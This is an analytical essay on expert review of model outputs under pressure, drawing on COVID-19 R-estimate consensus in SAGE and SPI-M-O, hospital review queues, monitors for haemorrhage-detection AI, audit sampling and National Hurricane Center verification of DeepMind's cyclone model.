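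The dates on published statements show how long the later steps took. SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2021) of 2 June used data up to 28 May, five days earlier, to estimate that R, the average number of people infected by each case, was between 1.0 and 1.2 in England. SAGE considered two other SPI-M-O statements, the *Consensus statement on COVID-19* (2020) of 21 October and the statement of 20 January 2021, the day after each was dated. If these dates are typical, the data were about six days old when SAGE discussed them.

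The last step could also take longer. In a week when SAGE did not meet, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser and Chief Medical Officer considered SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement, 3 November 2021* seven days after its date.

### Combining the teams' estimates

Maishman, Schaap and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical methods used to combine the effective reproduction number, R(t)*, explain how to turn the teams' separate estimates of R into one. The combined estimate is the simple average, and its uncertainty comes from

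variance = (sum of the teams' variances + k × τ²) / k²

where k is the number of teams and τ² measures how much the models differ beyond what their own ranges would explain.

For one region, 11 models gave central estimates between 0.70 and 0.94. The average is 0.80, and the formula gives a 90% interval of about 0.75 to 0.85. Statisticians usually give more weight to estimates with narrower ranges, but Maishman and colleagues weighted all the models equally, because a narrow range may just mean that a model leaves out some of the uncertainty. The two narrowest 90% ranges in their data, 0.790 to 0.800 and 0.818 to 0.843, support this choice. They do not overlap, so at least one was probably too narrow.

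But the combined interval describes uncertainty about the models' average, and that uncertainty usually shrinks as more teams take part. Three of the 11 models had ranges extending above 1, the level above which an epidemic grows. Anyone who saw only the combined interval would not have known that some teams considered growth possible.

SPI-M-O's members discussed the separate and combined estimates each week, then agreed on a range and a written summary rather than simply publishing the result of the formula. Graham Medley, who chaired the group, describes these discussions in *A consensus of evidence* (Medley, 2022). Members invited criticism with the phrase "tell me why I'm wrong" so often that they shortened it to TMWIW. Civil servants wrote most of the final text.

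Medley argues that seeking consensus provided peer review and limited the influence of any one member's preferences. He admits that it sometimes felt slow and cumbersome, but thinks the result was worth it. He also writes that evidence has very little value if it arrives after a decision, so even a thorough discussion helps little if it ends too late.

### What the agreed number hid

In *Collaborative outbreak modelling for decision support* (Sherratt, 2024), Katharine Sherratt reports that her team, one of those supplying estimates of R, got different results from positive tests, hospital admissions and deaths. If the virus had been spreading evenly through the population, all three should have given about the same R after allowing for delays. But hospital admissions and deaths mostly reflect infections among people at high risk, so the differences could have been an early sign of outbreaks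 in care homes.

Suppose R is estimated at 0.8 from positive tests and 1.2 from deaths. Infections may be falling in the general population and growing in care homes, which would call for testing and protection there. Averaging the two estimates to 1.0 would hide this difference and suggest that the epidemic is steady and no change is needed.

Sherratt's team presented this idea to SPI-M in early June 2020, but the group continued to combine estimates from different data sources. She suggests that members may have done so partly to treat all the teams fairly, although they knew the combination made little epidemiological sense. The idea was also hard to check, because data on deaths in care homes remained confidential until long after the first peak there. Wrong assumptions about reporting delays could have caused some of the differences between the estimates. A group in this position could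 publish its agreed range alongside the estimates from each data source.

Experts can also agree on a number that is out of date. In March 2020, SAGE's consensus was that UK cases were doubling every five or six days. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* describes how its researchers told SPI-M on 20 March that confirmed cases were doubling about every three days. A Public Health England team had reached the same preliminary estimate. Over two weeks, cases grow about sixfold if they double every five and a half days, and about 25-fold if they double every three. At the faster rate, six-day-old data understate the current number by a factor of four.

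According to the paper, established modelling groups and leading journals dominated the discussion, and most of the available estimates relied on data from China. Some caution about the UK figures was reasonable because they were scarce and changing quickly. But the group could have reported the faster estimate alongside the consensus, and explained what the faster estimate would mean for hospitals, while members kept arguing about which was right.

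Modellers also have to know which decisions are still open. Medley writes that until around January 2021, modellers often had to guess what the government might do. When modellers have to guess, experts can spend their limited time checking a forecast that nobody will use.

### Why reviewing everything can fail

SPI-M-O had to agree on a few important estimates each week, but a model in a hospital may produce a new output every few minutes, each for a patient who needs a decision soon.

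Suppose two doctors review these outputs and take an average of 15 minutes per case. Together they can clear eight cases an hour, but cases build up long before arrivals reach eight. Several may arrive at once after a quiet half-hour, and the doctors cannot get that half-hour back. A simple formula treats the doctors as a single reviewer who works twice as fast:

average minutes from arrival to completion = 60 / (8 − arrivals per hour)

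The table compares this with the result for two doctors who each take separate cases from a shared queue. Both calculations assume that cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely around the average.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of the doctors' time in use | Simple formula | Two separate doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 75% | 30 minutes | 34 minutes |
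| 7 | 88% | 1 hour | 1 hour 4 minutes |
| 7.5 | 94% | 2 hours | 2 hours 4 minutes |

The simple formula slightly underestimates the time to completion, because a case still takes one doctor 15 minutes even when nobody is waiting. In both columns, when arrivals rise from six to 7.5 an hour, the work increases by a quarter but the average time to completion more than triples.

The queue keeps growing if more than eight cases arrive an hour. With ten arrivals an hour, 24 cases will be waiting after 12 hours, and a new case will wait about three hours for a doctor. If the doctors are also tired or interrupted and take 20 minutes per review, they can clear only six cases an hour. After 12 hours, 48 cases will be waiting, and a new one will wait eight hours.

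Hospitals already have delays in expert review without AI. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* notes that delays in reading scans are more common when staff are short, when many patients arrive, and at night.

In a surge, a rule that doctors must review every output can therefore delay treatment for the patients it is meant to protect. Doctors may also cut each review to a minute or two, so every patient has a review on record but few get a proper one. Putting urgent cases first helps those patients but makes the others wait longer. To keep waits short, the hospital has to send its doctors fewer outputs, perhaps six an hour instead of all 20 the model produces.

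### Choosing the cases

Hospitals often choose the cases in which the model has the least confidence. This is easy to do, but it ignores how much harm an error would cause and whether a doctor could prevent it. A better measure of the value of a review is

chance that the model is wrong × chance that a review would correct the decision × harm avoided

The table applies this to three invented cases. It counts the harm from wrongly skipping a repeat blood test as 1.

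| Decision | Chance that the model is wrong | Chance that a review would correct the decision | Harm avoided | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to repeat a blood test | 40% | 75% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Whether to send home a patient with a head injury | 5% | 60% | 50 | 1.5 |
| Whether to admit a patient to intensive care who needs to go there anyway | 45% | 0% | 50 | 0 |

Reviewing the head injury is worth the most, and reviewing the intensive care patient is worth nothing because it won't change the decision. A rule based on low confidence would put the intensive care patient first and the head injury last. If some reviews take longer than others, the hospital should divide the value of each review by the number of minutes it takes.

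The harm figures are value judgements, and clinicians should agree on them before an emergency. A doctor who can examine the patient is more likely to correct a wrong decision, because they may notice something that the model has no data on. A doctor who sees only the model's inputs may have little to add. Reviewers can also overturn correct outputs, and a full calculation would subtract the harm from those mistakes.

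Unusual inputs need a separate rule, because a model may give wrong answers with high confidence for patients unlike those it was trained on. A computer can measure how much each new patient differs from the most similar earlier patients, and flag anyone who differs more than 99% of earlier patients did. This would normally flag about two of 200 patients a day. If an outbreak raised the number flagged to 40, two doctors would need five hours to review them. A jump that large is a reason to question the model's answers for all patients like these, as well as to review each case.

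### Learning to defer

Learning to defer replaces such rules with one that a computer learns from past cases. The developer needs the true outcomes, the model's predictions and the experts' own judgements. From these, the computer estimates two probabilities for each new case: m, the chance that the model is wrong, and h, the chance that an expert would be wrong. It sends the case to an expert when

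m − h > c

where c is the smallest improvement in accuracy that would justify using the expert's time. Some versions train the prediction model and this rule together, so that the model can concentrate on the cases it will keep.

A rule that sends experts the cases where the model is least confident can miss the cases where experts would help most. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being wrong about one patient and an expert has a 38% chance. Expert review would improve accuracy by only 2 percentage points. For another patient, the model has a 20% chance of being wrong and the expert 5%, so review would improve accuracy by 15 points. The rule would choose the first patient because the model is less confident about that case.

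The basic rule doesn't depend on how many cases are already waiting. Suppose c is 5 points and 30% of cases exceed it. When 20 cases arrive each hour, the doctors receive 6 of them. In a surge of 40 an hour, they would receive 12, which is more than they can review.

A version with a workload limit ranks the cases by expected improvement and sends only as many as the doctors can handle. If cases arrive one at a time, the system cannot rank those still to come, but it can raise c as the queue grows. Raising c until only 15% of cases exceed it would bring the number sent to doctors back to six an hour.

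When experts have different skills, the system can also choose who receives each case. Suppose one doctor is wrong about 5% of brain scans and 8% of chest X-rays, while a colleague is wrong about 15% and 10%. If each has time for one case, the first doctor should take the brain scan and the colleague the X-ray, even though the first doctor is better at both. Their error rates then add up to 15 percentage points, compared with 23 if they swapped.

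Learning to defer may be hard to use at the start of an emergency, because a new disease or a doctor's exhaustion can change both m and h. Refitting the rule requires new outcomes and new expert judgements on the same cases, whereas staff can change a written rule the same morning. A hospital could use the learned rule for familiar conditions and a written rule to send possible cases of the new disease to experts.

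### Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model

Some commercial AI products answer only yes or no, without a confidence score that a hospital could use to choose cases for expert review. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate confidence without access to a product's internal workings. Its Ensemble Monitoring Model, developed at Stanford, checks software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans.

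The researchers trained five neural networks with different designs on 18,370 public scans to do the same task as the product. Each network examines a new scan and gives its own yes or no, and the monitor counts how many of the five agree with the product. With advice from radiologists, the researchers then set these thresholds:

| Product's answer | More confidence | No change | Less confidence, so review closely |
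|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No bleed | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

The monitor was tested on 2,919 scans, of which 1,315 showed a bleed. The next table gives the results for a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration.

| Product's answer | All 5 agreed: right | All 5 agreed: wrong | At least one disagreed: right | At least one disagreed: wrong |
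|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 632 | 21 | 151 | 39 |
| No bleed | 847 | 117 | 697 | 415 |

The product was wrong on 9% of the scans where all five networks agreed with it, and on 35% of those where at least one disagreed. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign that the product is more likely to be wrong.

It is harder to say whether the alerts are worth the extra work. They clearly helped when the product reported a bleed. If 5% of scans showed a bleed, reviewing the doubtful reports would improve the accuracy of the product's positive answers by 38% in relative terms, and only 0.14% of scans would trigger an unnecessary alert. When the product reported no bleed, the benefit depended more on how common bleeds were. The table converts the published percentages into approximate numbers per 1,000 scans.

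| Share of scans with a bleed | Bleeds the product misses | Missed bleeds that trigger an alert | Unnecessary alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 121 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 61 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 20 | 4 | 14 |

Fang and colleagues found that the benefit of the alerts outweighed the false alarms only when 30% of scans showed a bleed. But they compared the improvement in accuracy directly with the false-alarm rate, as if an unnecessary review were as harmful as a missed bleed. Even if only 5% of scans showed a bleed, radiologists would do just three or four unnecessary reviews for each missed bleed they found, which many hospitals would probably accept. A bigger problem is that about four-fifths of the missed bleeds would trigger no alert.

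The calculated gains assume that radiologists correct every error the monitor flags, but real reviewers may not. Too many false alarms may also make them stop using a tool. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about software for the same task, and 34% agreed that the extra time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits. This figure reflects their opinions, not measurements of their time.

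The right threshold also depends on where the patients come from. At Stanford, 35% of inpatient scans showed a bleed, compared with 7% of scans from the emergency units. A disaster could change these shares within hours and make the chosen thresholds unsuitable.

A hospital could not build such a monitor in the first weeks of a new disease, because the networks need many labelled scans. Performance improved until the training set reached about 10,000 scans. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) adds that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race. A hospital would therefore have to test the monitor on its own patients, even for a familiar condition.

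### Confident errors and the audit sample

The product missed 532 bleeds, and all five networks agreed with it on 117 of them. A hospital that reviewed only the scans where the networks and the product disagreed would find none of those 117 errors. Many of these bleeds were very faint, so more networks of the same kind might miss them too. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous agreement could give doctors false confidence.

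Language models can make confident errors too. *Diagnostic Performance and Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* compared several models on X-rays for bone tumours. GPT-4.1, an older model, had the highest average stated confidence, at 91.1%, and the lowest accuracy, at 36.2%. A rule that sent doctors only its low-confidence answers would probably have missed most of its errors.

To find such errors, the hospital needs to include confident outputs in its audit sample. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 900 of them with high confidence. Experts review all 100 uncertain outputs and find 30 errors. They also check 60 of the 900 confident outputs, chosen at random, and find three errors, a rate of 5%. At that rate, the confident outputs would contain about 45 errors, more than the uncertain ones.

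The estimated overall error rate is (30 + 45) ÷ 1,000, or 7.5%. Dividing the 33 errors found by the 160 outputs reviewed would give 21%, which is far too high because the experts reviewed a much larger share of the uncertain outputs.

The estimate is still rough. With three errors in 60, the 95% interval for the error rate among confident outputs runs from about 1% to 14%, or from 9 to 125 errors. Even if the experts had found no errors, there could still have been up to about 45 at the same level of confidence.

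Experts need to check larger samples to find rare errors. If 5% of a hospital's scans showed a bleed, the Stanford results imply that about one in 110 unanimous "no bleed" answers would be wrong. A random sample of 100 such answers would contain no errors about four times in ten. The hospital would need to check about 340 to have a 95% chance of including at least one error.

Audit reviews do not have to be finished before treatment starts, so doctors can do them when it is quieter. The computer should still select cases from the busiest hours, when errors may be more common. The auditor should judge each case before seeing the model's answer and tell the treating doctor immediately if an error could still harm the patient. The auditor's labels can also correct a second model's estimate of the error rate, as in prediction-powered monitoring.

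If a team under pressure dropped the audit to give all its time to urgent cases, it would lose its only unbiased estimate of the error rate when the model is most likely to be getting worse. Reserving one review in eight for the audit would provide 24 audit cases a day if the two doctors, or others covering for them, work around the clock.

### What to settle before an emergency

Reviewers fall ill in epidemics, and hospitals move them to other work. Suppose a shift needs two reviewers and each has a 20% chance of being absent. With no deputies, both will be available 64% of the time. With one trained deputy who has the same chance of absence, at least two people will be available 90% of the time, and with two deputies this rises to 97%. An infection that spreads among colleagues would lower these figures, so the deputies should preferably work in different teams. The rota should give names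 and phone numbers for every shift, including nights.

The hospital can also set triggers for changing how it reviews. If it can review eight cases an hour, it might switch from reviewing every case to reviewing only those with the highest value once arrivals stay above six an hour or 12 cases are waiting. A separate trigger might be a fivefold rise in the share of unusual patients, or more errors in the audit than the hospital will tolerate. These numbers are examples, and each hospital would have to work out its own.

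Someone on every shift needs the authority to stop using the model without calling a meeting. Similarly, the April 2020 draft for SPI-M's forecasts let the working group sign off routine updates within a process the departments had already agreed. The hospital should write down who can stop the model, who then tells the wards to use the fallback, and who can restart it. An agency also needs another way to deliver urgent advice when the usual committee does not meet.

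Medley concludes that modellers and officials need to practise explaining ideas to each other, and that a well-drilled secretariat is essential. He notes that the official review of the 2009 influenza pandemic had warned against leaving this until an emergency.

The health department could rehearse its Monday timetable with data from a past winter. The organisers might withhold three hospitals' counts, send the lead reviewer home and put a fault in the data, while someone times each step. If writing the advice takes two hours instead of one, the department will have to move its data cut-off to 9:30 a.m. or find an hour elsewhere in the day.

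## Does expert review improve on the model?

Hurricane forecasting provides an unusually clear record of whether experts improve on a model, because forecasters publish a new prediction every six hours and later score it against what the storm did. In 2025, specialists at the US National Hurricane Center usually predicted a storm's strength more accurately than the leading AI model, but its path less accurately. The specialists could see the model's forecast before issuing their own, so the scores do not show how well they would have done without it. Measuring that requires an experiment in which people judge the same cases with and without the model's output.

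### How the Center began using AI

The Center spent 2024 and 2025 learning how the new models behaved, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Hogsett says staff and their partners tested the models before using any for operational decisions. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that operational use began in late June 2025. In 2026 the Center added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models' forecasts into one.

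A forecast based on conditions at noon goes out at 3 p.m., but DeepMind's noon run doesn't arrive until about 6:30 p.m. Forecasters therefore use the 6 a.m. run, shifted to match the storm's observed position and strength at noon. The Center also scores this shifted version, so it evaluates the model in the form forecasters actually use.

### The scores for 2025

The table's figures come from the Center's own evaluation, *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Track error is the distance between the storm's predicted and actual centres, in nautical miles (one nautical mile is about 1.15 miles). Intensity error is the difference between predicted and actual maximum sustained winds, in knots. HCCA is a consensus aid that weights models by their past performance and corrects their usual biases.

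| Average error in 2025 | Official forecast | DeepMind | HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 1 day ahead | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 |
| Atlantic track, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 |
| Atlantic track, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 1 day | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 |
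| Atlantic intensity, 1 day | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Atlantic intensity, 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 |
| Atlantic intensity, 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.3 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 1 day | 7.9 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 3 days | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 5 days | 14.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 |

The Center scores forecasts at eight lead times in each ocean, which makes 16 comparisons for track and 16 for intensity. DeepMind's model had the smaller error in 13 of the track comparisons. The official forecast had the smaller error in 12 of the intensity comparisons, with one tie. Cangialosi and colleagues describe the model as slightly better on Atlantic tracks at shorter lead times. That seems too modest, because the model's Atlantic track errors from one to three days ahead were 15% to 18% smaller than the forecasters'.

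The three-day Atlantic comparison covers 103 forecasts but only about 11 storms, because the model was unavailable for the first two of the season. Forecasts of the same storm are not independent, so one or two odd storms could have moved the average. But the model also had smaller track errors in eastern Pacific forecasts of 36 hours or longer, on a different set of storms, so luck is probably not the whole explanation.

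Hogsett says that over many storms the official forecast beats any individual model. In the Center's Atlantic results for 2023 to 2025, the official forecast did beat every individual model compared, and it was about as good as the best consensus aids. But that comparison does not include DeepMind's model, and Hogsett's claim is wrong for track forecasts in 2025.

The forecasters did better than the models in the most dangerous cases, when storms intensify rapidly. The Center scores predictions of rapid intensification by a critical success index, which is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, missed events and false alarms. If forecasters catch five of ten events and raise two false alarms, the index is 5 ÷ 12, or 0.42. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) reports that the official forecast had a higher index than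 every real-time model, including DeepMind's, for that season's Atlantic storms.

This may be partly because the Center scores the mean of DeepMind's ensemble. If 40% of the ensemble's members show a storm strengthening by 40 knots in a day and the rest show 10, the mean is 22 knots, below the 30-knot definition of rapid intensification. A forecaster who looks at the individual members can see a 40% chance of rapid intensification that isn't visible in the mean.

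Raw errors can also make reviewers look worse when their cases get harder. In 2025, the forecasters' average three-day intensity error in the Atlantic was 15.8 knots, up from 10.9 over the previous five years. But the error of a simple baseline, which uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour, rose from 19.2 knots to 31.6. The forecasters' error was therefore 50% lower than the baseline's in 2025, compared with 43% lower over the previous five years. Similarly, a hospital that counts only its reviewers' mistakes during an epidemic could blame them for a rise in errors that happened because patients were sicker.

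### Could forecasters have picked the best model in advance?

After any season, somebody can find a model that beat the experts, but forecasters could have used that model only if they had reason to trust it beforehand.

In June 2025 they had some reason to trust the model, but not much. Google's *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones* announced that the company was sharing the model's live forecasts with the Center and publishing its predictions for past storms, but the model had no record in live use. A new AI model could also be good at predicting one thing and bad at another. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European Centre's AI model predicted tracks better than its physics-based one in 2025 but showed essentially no skill on intensity. Even a model with a long record could do badly on a particular storm. Gizmodo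 quotes a meteorologist who put the average five-day track error of the American GFS, a physics-based model, at over 500 miles for Hurricane Melissa.

By 2026 the forecasters had a full season of results from DeepMind's model, and those results proved a good guide to how well it would forecast tracks that year. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compared the models' errors in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind's model again had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model, and its five-day errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's.

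It was harder to predict which model would do best on intensity. HCCA had the smallest intensity errors in Franklin's 2026 figures. In 2025 it had done worse than DeepMind's model in the Atlantic at every lead time from 36 to 96 hours, but better in the eastern Pacific at all eight lead times. The 2026 season was quiet in the Atlantic and very busy in the Pacific, so someone who had kept separate records for each ocean would have had a fair chance of choosing correctly.

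Forecasters were therefore reasonable to be cautious about a new model in 2025, though their caution probably made their forecasts somewhat less accurate. A gap of up to 30% in the second season is harder to justify in the same way.

### What "an extra day" means

DeepMind published its evidence in August 2026. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) describe training the model on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and a small table of nearly 5,000 past cyclones with their positions, winds and sizes. The table compensates for the coarse global data, which understate a cyclone's peak winds. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe underestimating storm strength as a persistent weakness of AI weather models.

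Alet and colleagues finalised the model's design using storms from 2022 and tested it on later ones. For each test year, they retrained it only on data from before that year. In 2023 and 2024 its average track error five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. The ensemble's error reached 230 kilometres at about 3.75 days, so the new model gave roughly 30 hours more warning at the same accuracy.

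The model's gain over the official forecast is well short of the extra day described in news reports. That figure comes from a comparison with other individual models, but the Center's forecasters already combine many models. The 2025 verification figures allow a rough comparison with the official forecast. The model's three-day Atlantic track error was 66.5 nautical miles, which is between the forecasters' errors at 60 hours (62.2) and 72 hours (81.4). Interpolating gives a gain of about nine hours, and the same calculation for the eastern Pacific gives about 15 hours. These gains are still useful when a county needs time to evacuate.

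The paper also reports that adding the model to a consensus lowered the track error by 28% on average and the intensity error by 6%. The model alone predicted intensity less accurately than the existing consensus at long lead times, but adding it still helped because its errors often differed from those of the physics-based models.

Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin, who judge the model, also co-wrote the paper on it. Anyone can recalculate the errors from the recorded forecasts and tracks, so there is little room for favouritism in the scores, but a separate group's analysis would still be welcome.

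### Melissa and Isaias

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots, making it a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest category. *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a presentation by Reinhart, a specialist at the Center, gives a preliminary death toll of 45 for Jamaica. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a tropical storm with winds of only 40 knots, the Center predicted that it would be a Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica, and almost three days before landfall it predicted Category 5.

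DeepMind's model predicted Melissa's track as well as the forecasters did, or slightly better, but the forecasters predicted its intensity more accurately than every model up to four days ahead. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that the Center credited DeepMind's model with increasing its confidence in the forecast. Experts and model together may have done better than either would have alone, although nobody knows what the experts would have predicted without the model.

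Hurricane Isaias formed in the Gulf in October 2026. Physics-based models mostly predicted a weaker storm, and at first they predicted it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted landfall on the western Florida Panhandle. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the Center's forecasters followed the AI closely and predicted a Category 2 hurricane in their first advisory, before the storm had a name. Michael Brennan, the Center's director, said they did so because the physics-based models were inconsistent from run to run and the AI models had proved reliable so far.

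Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 hurricane, after briefly reaching Category 3, according to WSB Radio's *Atlantic sees fewest named storms since 2014* (2026). KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* reports that, as in the 2025 figures, DeepMind's model was best on the track and the Center's blended forecast was better on intensity. The experts contributed to the track forecast mainly by recognising which model to trust. If they had given the physics-based models equal weight, they would have moved the forecast towards Louisiana.

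Two successes cannot show that this habit is safe. Freedman reports that Hogsett and a Google DeepMind representative both warned against judging the model by a single storm, and that Franklin found its performance in 2025 uneven from storm to storm. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, adds that not every competing AI model has matched the success of DeepMind's. Some of the tests described earlier suggest that AI models may also remain weak on record-breaking wind. The season-long figures support the same conclusion as the two storms and are better evidence for it than either storm.

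### Accuracy and steadiness

An official who has to order an evacuation also needs a forecast that doesn't swing from one update to the next. The Center deliberately gives up some accuracy for this. When a model's forecast shifts, the Center's forecasters usually move theirs part of the way and wait to see whether the shift persists.

Suppose a forecaster moves the official track halfway towards the model's latest track every six hours. If the model jumps 60 miles east and then jumps back, the official track moves 30 miles east and then returns to 15, and nobody in the new path has been told to leave unnecessarily. If the shift is real, the official track is 30, then 45, then 52.5 miles east of where it started. It is still 7.5 miles short 12 hours after the first change, and people on the eastern side have had less warning than they could have had.

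When Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but it swung back and forth before settling. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin judged that it had settled on the right track sooner. Some of the official forecast's larger error may therefore have come from keeping it steady.

It is unclear how large this tradeoff is. In the Center's figures for 2023 to 2025, the official forecast was steadier at four and five days than the main physics-based models and the consensus aids, but that comparison leaves out DeepMind's model. For Isaias, Brennan said the AI models were more consistent. If that becomes normal, forecasters will have less reason to hold back.

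### When review makes a good forecast worse

The track results support the argument that if a model is better than its reviewer, the reviewer's corrections may make the forecast less accurate on average. The usual reply is that experts have information that the model lacks. Both can be true, and a little algebra shows what determines whether the corrections help.

Suppose the reviewer's typical error is e, the model's is m, and the correlation between their errors is r. If neither is biased, the weight on the reviewer's view that gives the smallest combined error is

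weight = (m² − r × m × e) / (m² + e² − 2 × r × m × e)

The reviewer's estimate gets a weight above zero only if the correlation between the reviewer's errors and the model's, r, is less than the model's typical error, m, divided by the reviewer's, e. If the typical errors are 70 miles for the model and 100 miles for the reviewer, the correlation must be below 0.7.

| Correlation between the errors | Best weight on the reviewer | Error at the best weight | Error if the two count equally |
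|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 29% | 62 miles | 67 miles |
| 0.5 | 18% | 68 miles | 74 miles |
| 0.7 | 0% | 70 miles | 79 miles |

In the middle row, the reviewer has information the model lacks, because the best combination of their forecasts beats the model's 70 miles. But a reviewer who takes the midpoint between the two forecasts does worse than the model alone. Experts can therefore have extra information and still lower accuracy by giving it too much weight.

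The correlation will be lowest when the expert has a separate source of information. Dan Brown, who heads the Center's forecasting operations, told the news agency AFP that an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. Forecasters can also collect new data. When Hurricane Humberto complicated the forecast for nearby Imelda in 2025, the Center sent a research aircraft around both storms on the same flight for the first time. A doctor has the same kind of advantage over a model that receives only laboratory results, but much less of it when reading those results on a screen instead of examining the patient.

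An agency can find out where its experts help by scoring the model's raw output as well as the reviewed forecast, as the Center does. Its 2025 figures suggest giving forecasters plenty of freedom to change intensity but asking for a stronger reason before they move a track. The results can differ in other fields. In influenza forecasting, a human-judgement entry gave more reliable ranges than the models during one steep rise.

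### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias makes reviewers too ready to trust a model. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, perhaps because they remember an old error or distrust machines. Reducing one mistake can easily increase the other.

In an invented example, a doctor answers a yes-or-no question for each of 100 patients, such as whether they have pneumonia. Without help, the doctor would be right for 80 patients. The model is right for 90, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 patients, with the model right for 18 of these and the doctor for 8. The number of correct final answers depends on what the doctor does with those 26. The last column shows the results if drift reduces the model's accuracy to 70%.

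| What the doctor does when they disagree | Final accuracy, model 90% right | Final accuracy, model 70% right |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 80% | 80% |
| Switches to the model's answer half the time | 85% | 75% |
| Switches three-quarters of the time | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| Always switches | 90% | 70% |
| Switches in 80% of cases where the model is right and 20% where it is wrong | 92.8% | 86.4% |

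Switching half the time raises the doctor's accuracy by five points in ordinary conditions and lowers it by five after the drift, even though she behaves the same way in both. A hospital that measured the benefit of its model before an epidemic could therefore be wrong about whether the model helps or harms during one. Only the doctor in the last row, who can tell good advice from bad, is more accurate in both columns than either the model or she would be alone.

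Time pressure probably makes that harder. A doctor with two minutes instead of 15 may accept the model's answer without forming her own view, which is known as automation bias. Or she may dismiss good advice without reading it, as staff do when they receive too many alerts. Both could happen in the same emergency, on different wards.

The figures above are hypothetical, so a hospital would need to measure its own reviewers. It could give them past cases with known outcomes, first without the model's answer and, some weeks later, with it. It would include a known share of wrong answers and set a strict time limit for half the cases. The test must use past cases because nobody should put a deliberately wrong answer in a current patient's record. If reviewers followed 18 of 60 wrong answers when they had time and 30 of 60 when they were rushed, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with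 a 95% interval from about 3 to 37. The true uncertainty would be larger because answers from the same doctor tend to be similar.

### Five remedies

Recording a judgement before seeing the model's output makes the reviewer look at the case properly, and it leaves a record of how the output changed that judgement. But people may then defend their first answer. Suppose the doctor in the example above who switched half the time records her judgement first, and then accepts only 20% of the wrong advice but also only 35% of the right advice. Her final accuracy is 84.7% with the good model, about the same as before, and 80.1% instead of 75% with the degraded one. On these assumptions, recording a judgement first helps her only when the model is degraded. It also takes time, so a hospital short of reviewers might reserve it for decisions that are hard to reverse.

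Showing the model's confidence helps a reviewer only if that confidence is right under current conditions. Alet and colleagues checked this by dividing the spread of the ensemble's members by the size of its errors. A ratio of 1 means the spread is about right, and a lower ratio means the model is overconfident. The ratio was close to 1 for tracks at most lead times but somewhat below 1 for intensity, so a forecaster has more reason to doubt a narrow range of wind speeds than a narrow range of tracks. During an epidemic, a hospital could show the model's recent record beside its stated confidence, for example "of the last 50 answers given with 90% confidence, 36 were right".

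Explanations are most useful when they point to something the reviewer can check. If a screen shows that a high risk score rests mainly on one blood test, the doctor can check whether the laboratory mixed up the samples. A fluent explanation that she cannot check may only make a wrong answer more persuasive. Hurricane forecasters have managed largely without explanations so far. In the report KJZZ published, Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says he is uncomfortable not knowing why the AI gets the right answer. Brennan's confidence in DeepMind's model comes partly from knowing what data it learned from and partly from its record.

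A second reader helps most when working independently of the first. If one reader notices 60% of the model's errors and another notices 60% of those the first missed, together they find 84%. If the same errors are hard for both, and the second notices only a quarter of the errors the first missed, they find 70%. Two readers who have seen the model's answer first are likely to share its mistakes, so at least one should work without it. Two readers will also raise more objections to correct outputs than one would, and somebody has to settle those. Double reading would cut the capacity of the two-doctor team described earlier from eight cases an hour to four, which rules it out for most outputs in a surge.

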